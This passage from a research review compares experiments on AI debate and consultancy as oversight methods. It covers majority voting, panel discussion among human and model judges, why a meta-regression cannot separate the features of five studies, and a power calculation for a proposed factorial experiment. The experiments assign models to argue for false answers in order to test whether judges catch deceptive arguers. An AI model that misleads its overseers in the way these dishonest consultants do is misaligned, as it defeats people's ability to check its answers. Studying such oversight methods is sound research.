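Majority voting inflated the gains of about 19 points under human voting. A majority vote lowers accuracy when most people are wrong and raises it when most are right. These judges' accuracy rose from below 50% to above it, so voting lowered the starting figure and raised the final one. Individually, the 216 people in the groups improved by 13 points.

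Once everyone has read the debate, majority voting adds about four percentage points to accuracy. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right about 63% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Weighting votes by confidence changed the number of correct groups by only two out of 72. Voting did little for groups whose members mostly held the false general belief. They were right 42% of the time after debate, compared with 83% for groups that mostly held the true one.

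Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. People were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking about it for three to ten minutes, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Talking to two models, each defending one of the answers, raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could easily be due to chance.

For panels of model judges, using different models mattered more than adding judges. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy under any method. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3%, while panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies became slightly less accurate. In panels of three copies, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to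 agree, 54% of the outnumbered judges gave in. In the panels of copies, judges given the true belief also abandoned a correct minority view more often than judges given the false belief abandoned a wrong one, while the opposite happened in mixed panels.

The mixed panels combined different models with different demographic personas, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped. The researchers also didn't try voting with mixed panels, which might be the most useful combination. Most of the panels' scores were close to 50% by design, because in half of the panels most members had been told to believe something false.

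### Why a regression would fail

With many studies, a meta-regression could test whether effects are larger in studies with a particular feature. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies per feature. The pooled experiments provide only five comparable estimates, and studies that differ in one feature also differ in others.

| Comparison | Debate's lead | Hidden story with verified quotes | Judges' beliefs measured as true or false | Answer given after each session | Who argued |
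|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 10.5 points | Yes | No | Yes | People |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | −2.1 points | Yes | No | Yes | GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues | 10.0 points | Yes | No | No | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10.0 points | No | Yes | – | GPT-4o |
| Carro and colleagues | 8.9 points | No | Yes | No | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The three experiments that hid a story were also the only ones that used verified quotes, science fiction and judges with no opinion on the question. A regression would treat these features as one, so even a large gap between these experiments and the other two couldn't be attributed to any single feature. The weighted average lead is 8.8 points in those three and 9.8 in the other two, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 6 points.

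Adding more features would improve the regression's fit but make it less informative. Four unrelated features and a constant can fit five results perfectly, even if one of the features is irrelevant, such as the month of publication. There is also little disagreement to explain. Nearly all of it comes from the GPT-4 arm, so anything unusual about that arm would appear to be the cause.

### The closest pairs

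Comparing the most similar experiments is more informative. The two arms of Michael and colleagues' study used the same pool of judges, rules and type of question, and differed mainly in who argued. When people argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy was about six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy. This pattern would be expected if skill helps honest debaters and dishonest consultants most, but neither difference is statistically significant on its own.

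Even this pair differs in timing. The researchers collected GPT-4's debates and consultancies over roughly the same period but had begun the human debates months earlier. Some of the contrast between the two arms could therefore come from changes in who the judges were and how much practice they had.

The GPT-4 arm and Khan and colleagues' main test also make a useful comparison, because in both, people judged models arguing about hidden science-fiction stories. Consultancy accuracy was nearly the same, at 80% in the GPT-4 arm and 78% in Khan and colleagues' test. The results differed mainly because debate accuracy was 78% in the GPT-4 arm and 88% in Khan and colleagues' test. This counts somewhat against the idea that feedback produced the GPT-4 result by teaching judges to catch lying consultants, which should have made consultancy accuracy much higher in that arm. It doesn't rule the idea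 out. But Khan and colleagues' consultants were also more persuasive, so if feedback had improved the judges in the GPT-4 arm as well, the two consultancy scores should have been further apart.

Better debaters can explain at most part of the higher debate score, because debate also did well in Khan and colleagues' first trial, which used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues. Unless the gap is chance, something else must have helped. Khan and colleagues wrote different prompts and fixed the number of rounds. Their questions may also have been easier to settle with a single quote, since Michael and colleagues kept only questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context.

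### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to vary several features independently in one experiment. A factorial experiment does this by testing every combination of the features' versions. The design below has four features with two versions each, which makes 16 conditions.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
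| Protocol | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
| Source text | Hidden | Open to the judge for five minutes |
| Who argues | A weaker model | A stronger model |
| Practice sessions | Judge learns the right answer after each | Judge doesn't |

Everything else should stay the same, including the three rounds, verified quotes and equal word limits. Researchers would randomly assign judges to feedback or no feedback before the judging starts, because judges can't unlearn what feedback has taught them. Each judge could then work under both debate and consultancy.

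The number of judgments depends on what the experiment is meant to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

An 80% chance of detecting a nine-point lead, from 78% accuracy in consultancy to 87% in debate, requires 276 judgments in each condition, or 552 in total. If accuracy were lower, at 60% and 69%, the total would be about 880. Assuming independent judgments, only Khan and colleagues' test and the COVID-19 study were large enough to have that chance of detecting a nine-point difference. With 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy, Carro and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 21 points.

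Finding out why the lead varies takes more data than finding the lead. Suppose debate leads by nine points when the text is hidden and by nothing when the judge can read it. Testing that change means comparing four accuracies instead of two:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] ÷ 0.09²

If accuracy is 87% in hidden-text debates and 78% in the other three groups, each group needs 608 judgments, for a total of 2,432. The same judgments can also test whether the lead depends on the debaters or on feedback, because every condition contributes to every comparison. Three separate experiments would need three times as many judgments.

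These figures assume independent judgments. If each person makes six judgments and the correlation between them is 0.1, the design effect is 1.5 and the total rises to 3,648 judgments. That would take 608 judges and 228 questions, with each question appearing once in every condition so that no condition gets harder questions. Khan and colleagues had 691 questions for their model judges, so there are enough. Each judge's six questions would need to be about different stories.

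If each session takes nine minutes and each person does six practice sessions, the judges would spend about 1,100 hours, which would cost roughly $38,000 at Khan and colleagues' rate of $35 an hour. Their project took over a thousand hours of judging. Correcting for three tests would raise the total to about 4,900 judgments. Detecting a feature that only halved the lead would take roughly four times as many judgments, because the change would be half as large.

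Double consultancy would be the most valuable addition, and it would require eight more conditions and 1,824 judgments. It would show whether most of debate's lead over a single consultant comes from hearing both sides. It probably wouldn't show whether rebuttal adds anything. If the true gain from rebuttal is the two points that Arnesen and colleagues found with a model judge, detecting it would take over 7,000 judgments under each of the two protocols.

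Testing the effect of prior beliefs would require a separate experiment with different questions, because few people have an opinion about a science-fiction story they have never read.
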